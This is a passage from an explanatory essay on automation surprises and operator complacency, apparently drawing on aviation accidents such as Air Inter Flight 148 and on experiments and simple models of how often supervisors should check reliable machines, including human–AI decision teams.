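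One of the planted events resembled Flight 401. During a climb, the instructor pulled on the control column, which put the autopilot into control wheel steering, and the pilot had to say whether the aircraft would still level off at the chosen altitude. This was not one of the seven tasks that most of the pilots failed.

The answers about the throttle are strong evidence that inattention is not a complete explanation, because most pilots got the problem wrong even though someone had just directed their attention to it. Practice did not eliminate such misunderstandings, since the pilots with service experience did much better than the trainees on only three of the tasks. "I never knew that I did not know this," one participant said afterwards.

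But the experiment cannot show whether poor design or inadequate training caused the pilots' problems. Every pilot used the same system, so there was no clearer version to compare it with, and better teaching might have filled many of the gaps in their knowledge. Sarter and Woods replied that designers create the need for that knowledge when they add modes. This seems fair, but any powerful machine takes some learning, and Sarter and Woods had no measure of how much is too much. They had also chosen the tasks because pilots were known to find them hard, so the failure rates do not apply to flying in general.

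### What changed in newer aircraft

According to Sarter and Woods, early automation had few modes, its indications were in one place, and its mode changed only when the operator changed it. Later systems had more modes, which could affect one another and change in response to conditions outside the cockpit. Designers also reduced some older cues, such as the sight of the throttles moving and the sound of the engines responding.

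The first studies had covered only early computerised airliners, whose makers took a similar approach to automation. To find out whether a different approach would help, the same researchers surveyed pilots of the A320, whose automation has more authority and can carry out longer sequences by itself. In the survey, published in 1997, they asked the pilots what had surprised them, how they monitored the automation and what they thought of the aircraft's unusual flight controls. Sarter and Woods followed the survey with a simulation of complete flights, and wrote in *Team play with a powerful and independent agent* (2000) that losing track of modes "is not simply a pilot problem".

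The basic pattern was the same on the A320 as in the earlier studies, and Woods and Sarter drew on both for their 1998 conclusions about weak feedback and gaps in pilots' understanding. But more independent automation makes a different kind of error possible. A pilot who has the wrong mode in mind generally has to do something before harm results with a simple autopilot, whereas with automation that can fly from take-off to landing, harm can result if the pilot does nothing while it carries out an instruction they have misunderstood. Pilots can therefore make errors of omission as well as the older error of pressing the wrong button. A collection of incidents cannot show whether surprises became more frequent, however, since that would also require a count of flights without surprises.

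### The accident near Strasbourg

The most famous suspected mode error may have caused the crash of Air Inter Flight 148, an A320 flying from Lyon to Strasbourg on the night of 20 January 1992. According to the French Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993), the crew had prepared for one approach but switched to another late in the flight, after the controller warned that departing aircraft would delay them. They accepted the controller's offer of radar guidance to shorten the new approach.

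At 18.19 the controller cleared the crew for the final approach, and the aircraft began to descend at about the right place. Roughly a minute later it hit a wooded mountainside at about 2,620 feet, 10.5 nautical miles from the runway. Eighty-seven of the 96 people on board died. The captain had flown 8,806 hours, but only 162 of them on the A320.

RVS's *The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg*, a technical summary, gives the rate of descent as 3,300 feet a minute, when about 800 would have been normal. Suspicion fell on a control that set the angle of descent in degrees in flight-path-angle mode and the rate of descent in feet a minute in vertical-speed mode. A pilot who wanted to descend at 3.3 degrees would dial -3.3, but in vertical-speed mode the same digits, shown as -33, meant 3,300 feet a minute. Sarter and Woods pointed out that two such targets sound quite different when spoken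 but look almost the same on the display.

The difference is easy to calculate. On a steady slope,

rate of descent = ground speed × tan(angle of descent).

At 140 knots, a typical approach speed, an aircraft covers about 14,180 feet a minute over the ground. A slope of 3.3 degrees therefore gives

14,180 × tan 3.3° ≈ 820 feet a minute,

which is close to the normal rate that RVS gives. In vertical-speed mode the aircraft would descend at 3,300 feet a minute, four times as fast, and at the same ground speed its slope would be about 13 degrees. From the starting altitude of 5,000 feet, it would take almost three minutes to come down to the height of the crash at the lower rate, but only about 43 seconds at the higher one. So the mistake would also have taken away most of the time the crew had to notice it.

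This explanation fits the numbers very well, but the investigators did not treat it as proven. They compared scenarios in which the crew did and did not control the flight path, then reconstructed the one they thought most probable. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-111 F-GGED, Monday 20 January 1992* quotes their conclusion that the design of the controls "could have contributed" to the accident, "notwithstanding the possibility" of a failure in the control unit. RVS says they reached no definitive account of how the aircraft descended so fast. The commission still made recommendations about cockpit design. It explained in its report that some recommendations address points it could not prove, because doubt should favour safety.

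Other accounts express different degrees of certainty. In August 1993, Sarter and Woods cited Strasbourg as an example of the dangers of multiplying modes, based on a preliminary report and three months before the commission approved its final one. Flight International wrote only that the crew "may have" set the switch wrongly. It also reported that a court acquitted Airbus's former chief engineer of charges relating to the design, and that the interface had since changed.

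Mode confusion may explain the wrong instruction, but it doesn't explain why neither pilot noticed the result. The instruments would have shown a descent at four times the normal rate. The crew had just changed their plans and were busy with the approach, which is when the attention researchers would expect people to miss something. Air Inter had also chosen not to fit the aircraft with a ground-proximity warning system, because the system produced many false alarms.

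### Finding surprises by search

Accidents and questionnaires reveal a surprise only after someone has experienced it. In 2002 the computer scientist John Rushby described a way to look for surprises in the design itself, using *model checking*, a technique that engineers had developed to find errors in hardware and software. He demonstrated the method on the autopilot of the MD-88 airliner.

The analyst describes the automation as a state machine, which is a list of the states it can be in and the rules for moving between them. A second, simpler state machine represents what the pilot believes about the automation, and might be based on a training manual or interviews with pilots. A program then runs both machines through every sequence of events they allow, looking for a point where the automation does something the pilot wouldn't expect. If it finds one, it prints the events that led there.

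An invented example, loosely based on the kind of surprise Rushby studied, is an autopilot set to climb at a chosen rate and stop at 5,000 feet. Shortly before that height, it switches by itself to a "capture" mode that eases the aircraft into level flight. If the pilot changes the rate of climb during capture, the autopilot goes back to climbing and discards the instruction to stop. The pilot doesn't know about capture mode and believes the aircraft will stop at 5,000 feet whatever the rate of climb.

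| Event | What the autopilot will do | What the pilot expects |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot sets 5,000 feet and starts the climb | Climb, then stop at 5,000 feet | Climb, then stop at 5,000 feet |
| Aircraft gets close to 5,000 feet | Level off at 5,000 feet | Climb, then stop at 5,000 feet |
| Pilot increases the rate of climb | Keep climbing past 5,000 feet | Climb faster, then stop at 5,000 feet |

After the second event the autopilot has changed mode, but the aircraft will still do what the pilot expects. The third event causes the surprise. If the pilot had increased the rate of climb a little earlier, before capture began, the aircraft would have levelled off normally. A pilot could therefore make the same adjustment on hundreds of flights without discovering the rule, whereas the program would try both orders and find the bad one at once.

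Real pilots do have such gaps. Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, gave airline pilots short descriptions of automation doing something unexpected and asked them why it had happened. In one, a pilot selected a new altitude just as the autopilot was beginning to capture the old one, and the aircraft kept climbing. Of the 89 pilots who gave usable answers to this case, 49 per cent gave only acceptable explanations and 42 per cent gave none. Flight hours made no significant difference to how pilots performed on the scenarios.

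Model checking supports the design view most directly, because the imaginary pilot in the program never gets tired or looks away. If the program finds a surprise, the mismatch between the machine's rules and the pilot's beliefs is enough to produce it. But the result depends on the beliefs the analyst wrote down, and a real pilot may know more or less. The method also doesn't estimate how often the bad sequence will occur on real flights. In the example, the imaginary pilot never reads the display, whereas a real one might see the word "capture", know what it meant and leave the rate of climb alone.

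### When nobody looks

The most obvious reply to the design view is that a clear display does not help someone who is not looking at it. The 1993 experiment supports this reply, because busy participants with a steadily reliable routine missed most of its failures on simple gauges, where no hidden mode could be to blame. One of the complaints that Woods and Sarter collected from pilots, "Unless you stare at it, changes can creep in," also fits this reply.

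But pilots can look at the right display and still miss a change, as those who took minutes to notice the missing guidance signal did. The sign they needed to see was a disappearance, as it was on Flight 401 when the letters "ALT" went out. People overlook something that has vanished much more easily than something that has appeared, so designers can affect how much a pilot notices at a glance. They can also use sound to alert a person who is looking elsewhere, although the half-second chime on Flight 401 shows that this may not work either.

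The design also affects where people look. Mumaw (2000), in *What's it doing now?*, a presentation on Boeing's research into mode awareness, asked whether monitoring breaks down because pilots scan the instruments poorly or because they know too little about how the system behaves. He thought the two were closely connected. A pilot who knows that the autopilot is about to change mode will check the display at that moment, while one who does not know that it can change has little reason to. The second pilot would look inattentive in eye-tracking data, but the underlying problem would be that the pilot had never learned the rule for the mode change.

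Incident reports rarely settle the dispute. Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, found that pilots' own actions had set off 66 per cent of the reported surprises with a known trigger, but most of those actions were responses to a controller's instruction or an equipment problem. Either side could cite these cases as evidence. The experiments are more helpful because each removes one of the explanations. People still missed failures when the gauges were simple, and pilots still misunderstood the automation when asked about it directly. Both problems are therefore real, but neither experiment shows which causes more trouble in actual use.

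The design view also shows a limit in how reliability is usually measured. When the crew's aircraft flew past its descent point, the computer was doing what its designers had programmed it to do with the altitude it had been given. By the usual measure it was perfectly reliable, and there was no failure for anyone to catch. Engineers could eliminate every malfunction from such a system without making this kind of surprise any less common.

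## The view that "complacency" misdescribes sensible behaviour

A person who checks a reliable machine only occasionally may be dividing their attention well. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who studied how people supervise machines, argued in 2000 that operators are complacent only if they check less often than an ideal observer would in the same job, and that missing a failure does not by itself show complacency.

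Sidney Dekker also objected to the word, in papers with David Woods in 2002 and Erik Hollnagel in 2004. They argued that "complacency" is a folk label that people apply after an accident, that it merely renames the bad outcome, and that no evidence could refute it. Moray and Inagaki's objection is milder because it allows that someone might measure complacency properly.

### How often a sensible person would check

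A simple illustrative model of inspection, with invented numbers, makes Moray and Inagaki's point precise. Suppose somebody supervises an automated pumping station. The automation handles most faults but occasionally misses one. Missed faults occur at a rate of f per hour, and each costs L per hour until the supervisor checks the station. Each check costs c.

If the supervisor checks every T hours, the checks cost c/T per hour. A fault is equally likely to start at any point between two checks, so it lasts T/2 hours on average and costs LT/2. The total cost per hour is therefore

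c/T + fLT/2.

Checking more often increases the first term and reduces the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives the best interval:

T = √(2c/(fL)).

With c = 1, L = 200 and f = 0.01 (one fault in 100 hours), the supervisor should check every hour. If engineers improve the automation until only one fault in 10,000 hours gets past it (f = 0.0001), the best interval rises to 10 hours because failures are rarer.

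An investigator who visited after a fault might think the second supervisor negligent. With hourly checks, a fault runs for half an hour on average, while with his checks every 10 hours it runs for five hours and does ten times the damage. Yet he checks at the best possible rate, and his station's total costs are a tenth of the other's. Experimenters could make the same mistake, since they have often counted any missed failure or slow response as complacency. If they counted only the faults found within half an hour, the supervisor who checks hourly would have a detection rate of 50 per cent and the other 5 per cent.

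A pilot who has to neglect the steering to check a gauge loses more with each check than one who has nothing else to do. If that loss, c, is four times as large, the best interval between checks doubles. This could explain why people in the 1993 experiment missed many failures only when they had other tasks.

### What the model leaves out

The formula assumes that damage builds up steadily. In an aircraft, a fault might do no harm for ten seconds and then kill everyone on board. If d is the time available and K is the cost of the disaster, checks that are T hours apart (with T at least as long as d) catch a share d/T of the faults in time. The cost per hour becomes

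c/T + fK(1 − d/T) = fK + (c − fKd)/T.

The supervisor should now check every d hours if fKd is larger than c, and not at all if it is smaller. With ten seconds available, c = 1 and f = 0.0001, checking is worthwhile if the disaster is worse than having to make 3.6 million checks. At one second each, those checks would take 1,000 hours, and an airliner crash is clearly worse than that. But nobody could look at every instrument in a cockpit every ten seconds, so a fault like this needs an alarm or an automatic safeguard rather than a more conscientious pilot.

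The supervisor also has to know how often faults get past the automation. If one does so every 10,000 hours, a person who works 2,000 hours a year would meet one about every five years. Someone who saw none in the first year could easily be supervising a machine that fails five times as often, for which the best interval between checks would be about four and a half hours instead of ten.

Under the model, some lapses are still unreasonable. The crew of Flight 401 were only 2,000 feet up, where an unnoticed descent could kill them within minutes, and a look at the altimeter would have taken about a second. It is hard to think of reasonable values for c and L that would justify four minutes without one. Moray and Inagaki worried that people blame the operator before weighing these factors. Aerossurance quotes their warning that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor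 systems design", a view close to that of Sarter and Woods.

In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) tried to supply the missing standard for a laboratory task. They worked out the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated. They assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention, then applied the model to previously published results.

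Participants with constant, highly reliable automation did monitor less efficiently than the others, which gives the attention researchers some support. But their monitoring became more efficient over time. Bagheri and Jamieson thought this was inconsistent with complacency as the cause of the participants' poor monitoring. It also fits poorly with the idea that a habit of not looking strengthens as the machine keeps working.

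Their optimum also differed from the inspection model's in that it did not depend on how reliable the automation was. The best checking rate evidently depends on which costs the modeller includes. A researcher who calls somebody's monitoring "sub-optimal" therefore has to justify the choice of costs as well as measure how often the person checked.

### A label for what went wrong

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, used complacency as their main example of three faults in how researchers explain behaviour. A folk model swaps one label for another, cannot be falsified, and is easily stretched to cover situations it was never meant for.

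Accident inquiries show most clearly why claims of complacency are hard to falsify. An investigator asks why the crew missed a warning and concludes that they were complacent, but the only evidence of complacency is the missed warning. Nobody would have called them complacent if they had checked just as rarely but caught the warning.

A definition that Aerossurance quotes from Wiener's 1981 seminar paper is open to the same criticism. It attributes complacency to "the very things that should prevent accidents", such as experience, training and knowledge. An investigator who blames beginners' mistakes on inexperience and veterans' on complacency can explain any mistake, however experienced the person who made it.

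The idea of complacency can be stretched. Aerossurance describes a British investigation of accidents and near misses in which trains hit or almost hit people working on the track. "Complacency and over familiarity" was the most common factor, classified in 75 per cent of the cases going back to 2005. In one near miss, at Bessacarr near Doncaster in 2015, a team was walking back from its place of work while trains were still running. Everyone in the team agreed complacency was a factor. They had made the walk earlier without trouble and assumed they could do it again after lunch.

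No automation was at fault at Bessacarr, so the case has little in common with a pilot who stops watching a gauge. The earlier walk explains the decision quite well, and calling the team complacent adds little except blame. Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety consultant whose work Aerossurance discusses, proposed asking whether people failed to see a risk or saw it and accepted it. This separates two problems that may need different remedies, but somebody must still judge what the workers were thinking. Dekker and Hollnagel wanted researchers to rely less on inferred mental states and more on how people perform.

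### The reply

Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens answered the folk-model papers in 2008. They wrote that many experiments support the criticised concepts, and that researchers can measure them through behaviour, bodily signals and people's own reports, and model them on a computer. They also argued that the concepts are distinct from performance. For example, two pilots might fly equally well while one is close to the limit of what he can handle. If researchers can detect that before anything goes wrong, they are doing more than renaming the outcome.

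This is a good answer for situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on around them), mental workload and trust in automation. It does not cover complacency. Trust comes closest, but people's reported trust is only loosely related to how they monitor, so a sound measure of trust would not be a measure of complacency.

Other work answers the charge more directly. Metzger and Parasuraman counted controllers' eye fixations, which gave them evidence of inattention that did not depend on the missed conflict. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a computer simulation that reproduces the basic complacency effect, as well as the effects of variable reliability, task complexity, and handing control back to the operator from time to time. A theory precise enough to run on a computer can be refuted because it can give wrong answers,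 although matching known results is an easier test than predicting new ones.

Researchers have also moved towards Moray and Inagaki's definition, at least in words. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) defines complacency as "sub-optimal monitoring of automation performance". But the scale it presents is meant to measure a trait, people's general tendency to be complacent. A high score would not show that somebody had checked a particular machine too rarely. Dekker and Hollnagel would presumably see the scale as a step in the wrong direction.

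### Two experiments

Years before this exchange, Thackray and Touchstone looked for complacency and mostly did not find it (*A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, 1989). They worked for the US aviation regulator, which planned to give controllers more computer aids. In their study, 40 students watched a simulated radar screen for two hours as 16 aircraft moved along two flight paths. The students had to notice whenever two aircraft on the same path were at the same altitude, which meant constantly comparing numbers.

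Half of the students did this without help. The other half had an aid that displayed a message for 22 of the 24 such pairs. The experimenters told these students that the aid would miss a few pairs and that catching those was an important part of their job. The aid missed one pair about 15 minutes into the session and another near the end.

Thackray and Touchstone expected the aided students to depend increasingly on the aid and so do worse than the unaided students, especially late in the session. Instead, the aided students found 35 of the 40 conflicts that the aid missed, and the unaided students found 36 of the same 40. The aided students took longer to find the first one, averaging 28 seconds against 14, a statistically significant difference. By the end of the session the times were 26 and 24 seconds, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

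This result helps both sides. Thackray and Touchstone said in advance what complacency should look like and then reported that they had not seen it, so the idea can be falsified when someone defines it carefully enough.

The slow start, on the other hand, illustrates Moray and Inagaki's point. The unaided students had to find 24 pairs themselves, and the aided students only two. If the inspection model applied and nothing else differed, pairs that were twelve times rarer would justify intervals between checks about three and a half times as long (the square root of 12), and detection times would lengthen in proportion. The aided students took only twice as long as the unaided students at first, and hardly any longer by the end. The comparison is very rough, because the times include searching the screen and the students did not know how often the aid would fail. But it suggests that the aided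 students may have been checking more than they needed to at the start, when their slow responses could have been called "complacent".

The attention researchers can explain why the study found no effect on detection, since these students had no separate manual task competing for their attention. The study was also small. All of the misses came late in the session, when 15 of the 20 aided students and 16 of the 20 unaided students caught the failure. With groups of that size, a real difference of 20 percentage points could have gone unnoticed.

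In earlier multiple-task simulations, participants had missed failures of the automation, perhaps only because they were looking at another part of the screen. Duley, Westerman, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997) tested this in a similar simulation by laying the display for the automated task over the display for the manual task. Participants still missed failures of the automation while doing the manual task, even though they had both displays in view at once.

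This is harder to reconcile with sensible sampling. If a check took only an eye movement, the new layout would have made it almost effortless, and an ideal observer would have checked nearly all the time. A defender of Moray and Inagaki's view could answer that the real effort in a check is the thought it takes, which the new layout did not reduce. The 1989 experiment fits this answer, since the aided students were slower at first to notice two matching altitudes but as quick as the others to spot an obvious change on the screen (three Xs in place of an altitude).

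That answer is plausible. But if checking happens in the mind, an eye tracker cannot count checks, and the claim that operators check sensibly becomes about as hard to refute as the claim that they are complacent.

### The missing measurement

Whether anyone has measured an optimal checking rate in a real workplace is still disputed. Bagheri and Jamieson's optimum applies to a simulation. Parasuraman and Manzey's definition avoids this problem by accepting a "standard" rate instead, such as one set by a company rule. But a rule may require more checking than anyone could manage alongside their other duties, and falling short of such a rule is not complacency in Moray and Inagaki's sense.

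An airline could perhaps estimate from its maintenance records how often faults get past the automation. It is much harder to estimate how much a check interferes with a pilot's other work, because that depends on what else the pilot ought to be doing then. Thackray and Touchstone thought that definitive answers might require lengthy field studies, in which experimenters introduce rare failures under real or highly realistic conditions. Such a study would measure how many failures people catch. To show that people should have caught more, the researchers would also have to work out what other work would have suffered from the extra checking.

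## The view that better machines are worth the lost vigilance

A supervisor who checks too little can still be safer than one who checked well a generation ago, if the machine now fails much less often. People who take this view can accept that complacency is real and even unreasonable, but they hold that better machines prevent at least as much harm as complacency causes.

### The airline record

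Airliners have become safer as their cockpits have become more automated. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counts one fatal accident for every 3.5 million flights from 2012 to 2016 and one for every 5.6 million from 2021 to 2025, so the rate fell by more than a third. Single years vary a good deal. In 2025 there were eight fatal accidents, compared with a five-year average of six, and 394 people died on board, about twice the average. Two crashes accounted for more than three-quarters of those deaths.

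Automation cannot explain the whole fall. In 2025, airlines on IATA's safety-audit register had 0.98 accidents of all kinds per million flights, and other airlines had 2.55. Over the latest five years, jets registered in Africa had 5.37 accidents per million flights and jets registered in North Asia had 0.14, although the North Asian figure comes from only about one accident a year. Airlines in both regions buy jets from the same few manufacturers, so much of the gap probably comes from maintenance, training, regulation and airports. IATA found that airport facilities contributed to 16 per cent of the accidents in 2025, and that rigid obstacles near runways had probably made some survivable accidents fatal.

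Individual devices, like the ground-proximity warnings that Wiener and Curry praised, provide better evidence of cause. But these warnings add a check instead of removing one, so their success is weak evidence of whether lost vigilance matters.

The accident record shows that any harm from lost vigilance has been smaller than the combined gains from everything else. Better training and safer runways may have been making up for lost vigilance in the cockpit.

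### The arithmetic

The argument can also start from the formula for uncaught failures, f × m, where f is the share of cases in which the machine fails and m is the share of those failures that the supervisor misses.

Suppose engineers raise a machine's reliability from 99 to 99.9 per cent, and its supervisor relaxes so much that detection drops from 80 to 30 per cent. Missed failures then fall from 2 to 0.7 per 1,000 cases. (These detection rates are invented, and only experiments can show how far detection really falls.)

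Using 1 for the old machine and 2 for the new one, missed failures become rarer whenever

f₁/f₂ > m₂/m₁.

In the example, the change is worthwhile because failures become ten times rarer while the share missed becomes only three and a half times larger. Since m₂ cannot be more than 1, improving reliability by a factor of more than 1/m₁ reduces missed failures whatever the supervisor does. If the supervisor missed 20 per cent of failures at first, any improvement of more than fivefold is enough. With the tenfold improvement in the example, a supervisor who stopped checking altogether would miss one failure per 1,000 cases, half as many as the alert supervisor of the old machine.

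This guarantee is most useful where supervision was already poor. In the 1993 experiment, participants whose automation had constant reliability caught only a third of its failures, so automation just over one and a half times as reliable would have made up for their not monitoring it at all. But if a crew catches 99 per cent of failures, the machine would have to become 100 times more reliable before its designers could ignore the effect on the crew's vigilance.

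### What can reverse the result

Missed failures per 1,000 cases are not the same as harm. If people use the machine N times and each missed failure does an average amount of harm H, then

total harm = N × f × m × H.

In the example, f × m fell by a factor of about 2.9. If people then use the new machine twice as often and each missed failure does one and a half times as much damage, N × H triples and total harm rises slightly.

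Whether using a machine more leads to more accidents depends on what it replaces. If it takes over work in which people made more mistakes, the machine's failures may multiply while the total number of accidents falls. Developers of driverless cars make this case when they compare their cars' crash rates with those of human drivers. But people who trust a reliable machine may also do things they would otherwise have avoided, such as flying in weather that would once have kept them on the ground, and any resulting accidents add to the total.

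The failures that remain may also be worse. Engineers can most easily fix failures that are common and well understood, so the rest tend to come from unusual combinations of events that nobody has trained for. Bainbridge thought that designers leave these cases to the operator. The guarantee holds even if nobody notices the remaining failures, but it fails if they do enough additional damage.

An average failure rate doesn't show whether failures happen together. If each of a fleet's 1,000 vehicles has a one-in-1,000 chance of failing on any day, an average of one fails per day. A software fault that stops the whole fleet on one day in 1,000 produces the same average. Mechanics and rescue services can deal with one breakdown a day, but 1,000 at once would overwhelm them, so each failure would do more harm.

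Satellite navigation has a weakness of this kind. In spoofing, someone transmits false signals that mislead a receiver about its position, and one transmitter can affect every aircraft within range. According to IATA, reported spoofing of aircraft rose by 193 per cent between 2023 and 2025, although backup systems still allow the aircraft to fly safely.

### An aid that was wrong too often

Sarter and Schroeder's 2001 icing experiment, *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, provides measured numbers for this kind of calculation. Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 approaches in a simulator. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had an aid that located the ice, and nine had one that recommended a response.

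Sarter also co-wrote a later paper on the project, *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002), which describes the flights in more detail. Ice formed on the wings in eight approaches, on the tailplane (the small horizontal wing at the back) in another eight, and not at all in four. Pilots had to respond differently depending on where the ice was, and the aids were right only 70 per cent of the time.

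Without an aid, pilots stalled in 30 per cent of encounters with ice, which means that the iced surface stopped producing enough lift. With correct information from an aid they stalled in 18.08 per cent, and with wrong information in 88.89 per cent. If an aid is right in a share p of cases, the overall percentage of stalls is

18.08p + 88.89(1 − p).

This is less than 30 only if

p > (88.89 − 30)/(88.89 − 18.08) ≈ 0.83.

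The aid therefore reduces stalls overall only if it is right more than about 83 per cent of the time. At the 70 per cent accuracy that the experimenters used, the formula gives stalls in about 39 per cent of encounters, so the pilots would have stalled less often without the aid. At 99 per cent accuracy, it gives stalls in about 19 per cent of encounters.

This threshold is calculated from the experiment's stall rates, not measured directly. The calculation assumes that both rates stay constant as the aid improves, but pilots who had used a nearly perfect aid for years might well check it less and follow its rare mistakes more often. Even if wrong information always led to a stall, though, the accuracy the aid needs would rise only to about 85 per cent. The size of the experiment is a bigger worry, because with nine pilots in each group the stall rates could be quite inaccurate.

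Skitka's students gained about eleven correct responses on 88 events and lost about six on the other twelve, so the same calculation gives a break-even point of 80 per cent. The two figures may be close by coincidence. Both are far below the reliability of airliner automation, which suggests that a good aid can be worth having even when people follow its errors.

Bragg and colleagues thought pilots might be better off with direct instructions when they have to act at once, even if some of the instructions are wrong. When there is more time, or when a wrong action would be very dangerous, they preferred a display that shows the problem and leaves the choice to the pilot.

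### When the person makes the machine worse

Pilots with an automated aid can do better than pilots without one but worse than the aid alone. Few experimenters could test this in an aircraft, but many have tested it on decisions such as whether a scan shows cancer.

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 such experiments in a 2024 meta-analysis. They measured differences in Hedges' g, in which 1 means one standard deviation. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse by 0.23 than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The combination did better than the person by 0.46 where the person was the better of the two, but worse than the AI by 0.54 where the AI was better. In one example, which *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) repeats, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time,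 people 55 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Vaccaro and her colleagues found losses in decision tasks but gains in tasks that required people to create something. They found no overall effect when they included only studies from 2022 and 2023.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their earlier analysis for newer systems, using 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experimenters had measured the AI alone. AI agents also did the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers themselves at each stage. Still, the pattern has now appeared in two sets of studies with almost no papers in common.

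Complacency cannot explain why a person working with a machine does worse than the machine alone. Someone who accepted every answer without looking would score exactly as well as the machine, so a person can score lower only by overturning correct answers.

Suppose the machine is right in a share R of yes-or-no decisions. The person corrects a share D of its wrong answers and overturns a share w of its right ones. Together they are right in

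R(1 − w) + (1 − R)D

of cases. This is more than R only if

D/w > R/(1 − R).

If a machine is right 90 per cent of the time, a person supervising it improves accuracy only if they are more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one. Someone who corrects half of the errors and overturns a tenth of the right answers has quite good judgement, but lowers overall accuracy to 86 per cent. If the machine is right 99 per cent of the time, the ratio has to exceed 99. As machines improve, supervisors therefore have to become more discriminating or leave the answers alone.

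A 2025 paper in *IEEE Transactions on Human-Machine Systems* by Rieger, Onnasch, Roesler and Manzey discusses why very dependable decision aids often produce disappointing results and what might be done about it. Manzey had earlier helped build the case that people check automation too little. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, an article for general readers that draws on the paper, describes the same pattern in medical diagnosis, baggage screening and matching faces to photographs. It suggests three reasons: people want to contribute to decisions they are responsible for, they underestimate how good the AI is, and they trust human judgement more.

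An earlier experiment supports the first reason more than the second. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) had 80 students sort intact products from faulty ones with the help of an alarm system. They set the difficulty so that an unaided student would do better than a system that was right 70 per cent of the time but worse than one that was right 90 per cent of the time. Students with the better system relied on it too little. They trusted it about as much as they trusted themselves, although it was clearly more accurate. But their self-confidence did not affect how much they relied on it. Wiczorek and Meyer suspected that the students saw the task as teamwork, in which both partners should play a part.

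Telling the students after each decision whether they had been right improved their results with the better system. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a re-analysis of the studies in the 2024 meta-analysis, also found tentative evidence that people did better where they got such feedback. Telling people how reliable an aid is may not be enough. In *The effect of known decision support reliability on outcome quality*, Starke and Baber gave 36 people an aid for detecting financial fraud, and only those who knew it was 100 per cent reliable followed it systematically.

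These people interfered too much, whereas participants in the complacency experiments checked too little, probably because the tasks differed. In the 1993 simulation, people had to notice a fault while they were busy steering, and nothing prompted them to look. In most of the decision experiments, people have to look at every case and give an answer, so they can overrule the machine every time. A pilot who takes over unnecessarily from an autopilot may also do no harm, whereas overturning a correct diagnosis is always a mistake. The findings on teams are therefore more relevant to officials and doctors than to pilots.

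At least one experiment on decision-making is evidence against the view that better machines are worth the lost vigilance. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters who had a better AI evaluated résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect. This can happen when the improvement in the machine is small. For example, if reliability rises from 80 to 85 per cent while the share of failures people detect falls from 60 to 40 per cent, missed failures increase from 80 to 90 per 1,000 cases.

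### A condition for high-stakes decisions

To decide when better machines are worth the lost vigilance, the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues proposed in 2019 that organisations should generally not use algorithmic tools for high-stakes or safety-critical decisions unless the tools are significantly better than people at the decision, or at the part of it the tools take over.

Like Wiener and Curry, Zerilli and his colleagues thought the danger came from tools that are good enough for people to stop checking them but not good enough to leave alone. They doubted that training could solve this problem, so they recommended dividing a decision into parts. The machine would handle only the parts it clearly does better than people, and people would do the rest without interfering in the machine's parts.

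Their example was New Zealand's public accident insurer, which handles about two million claims a year and accepts about 96 per cent of them. It planned a program that would approve simple claims, such as one for stitches in a cut, and send complicated ones to its staff. The program could not reject claims, so its worst mistake would be to approve one that it should have sent to the staff. The staff would spend their time on cases that needed thought instead of watching a computer approve claims.

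The rule closely resembles the guarantee in the arithmetic. If a machine makes fewer errors than a person working alone, replacing that person reduces errors even if nobody checks the machine. The rule is cautious because it ignores the benefit of any checking that does happen. Suppose a person makes errors in 5 per cent of cases and a tool in 6 per cent. A supervisor who caught half of the tool's errors and overturned none of its right answers would reduce the total to 3 per cent, but the rule would still exclude the tool. Zerilli and his colleagues allowed exceptions for tools with information that people lack, but urged great caution.

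In another respect the rule is not cautious enough. It treats "better than human" as nearly the same as "near perfect", but one of the examples given with it was a program that predicted US Supreme Court rulings correctly 75 per cent of the time, against 60 per cent for legal experts. That program is better than the experts and still wrong in a quarter of cases, so inattention to its errors would matter a great deal. The rule also requires fewer errors rather than less harm. A tool that makes half as many errors as a person will do more damage if each one is three times as serious.

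Showing that a machine meets the condition can also be very hard, because when failures are rare, a system has to run for a long time before a clean record means much. The current rate is one fatal accident in 5.6 million flights. By a standard statistical rule, a new type of automation would need about 17 million flights without a fatal accident, more than five months of all the world's airline flights, before anyone could be 95 per cent confident that its rate was no worse.

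Some reasons for keeping a person in charge do not depend on error rates. Soeffker and Shyshova (2025) ask whether a more reliable machine should be subordinate to a person, and note that in practice people usually get the final decision for legal, safety or moral reasons. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which a simulated AI that was always right reduced a human overseer's six possible actions to four, two or one. Restricting the overseer can make the outcome safer, but it may also undermine the moral responsibility that was the reason for having an overseer. Zerilli's division of labour has the same problem wherever it bars people from changing the machine's decisions.

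## Does checking get worse as reliability rises?

Nearly everyone expects the detection rate to fall as a machine becomes more reliable, because a supervisor who learns that failures are rare has less reason to look for them. The four views disagree about how far it should fall and why.

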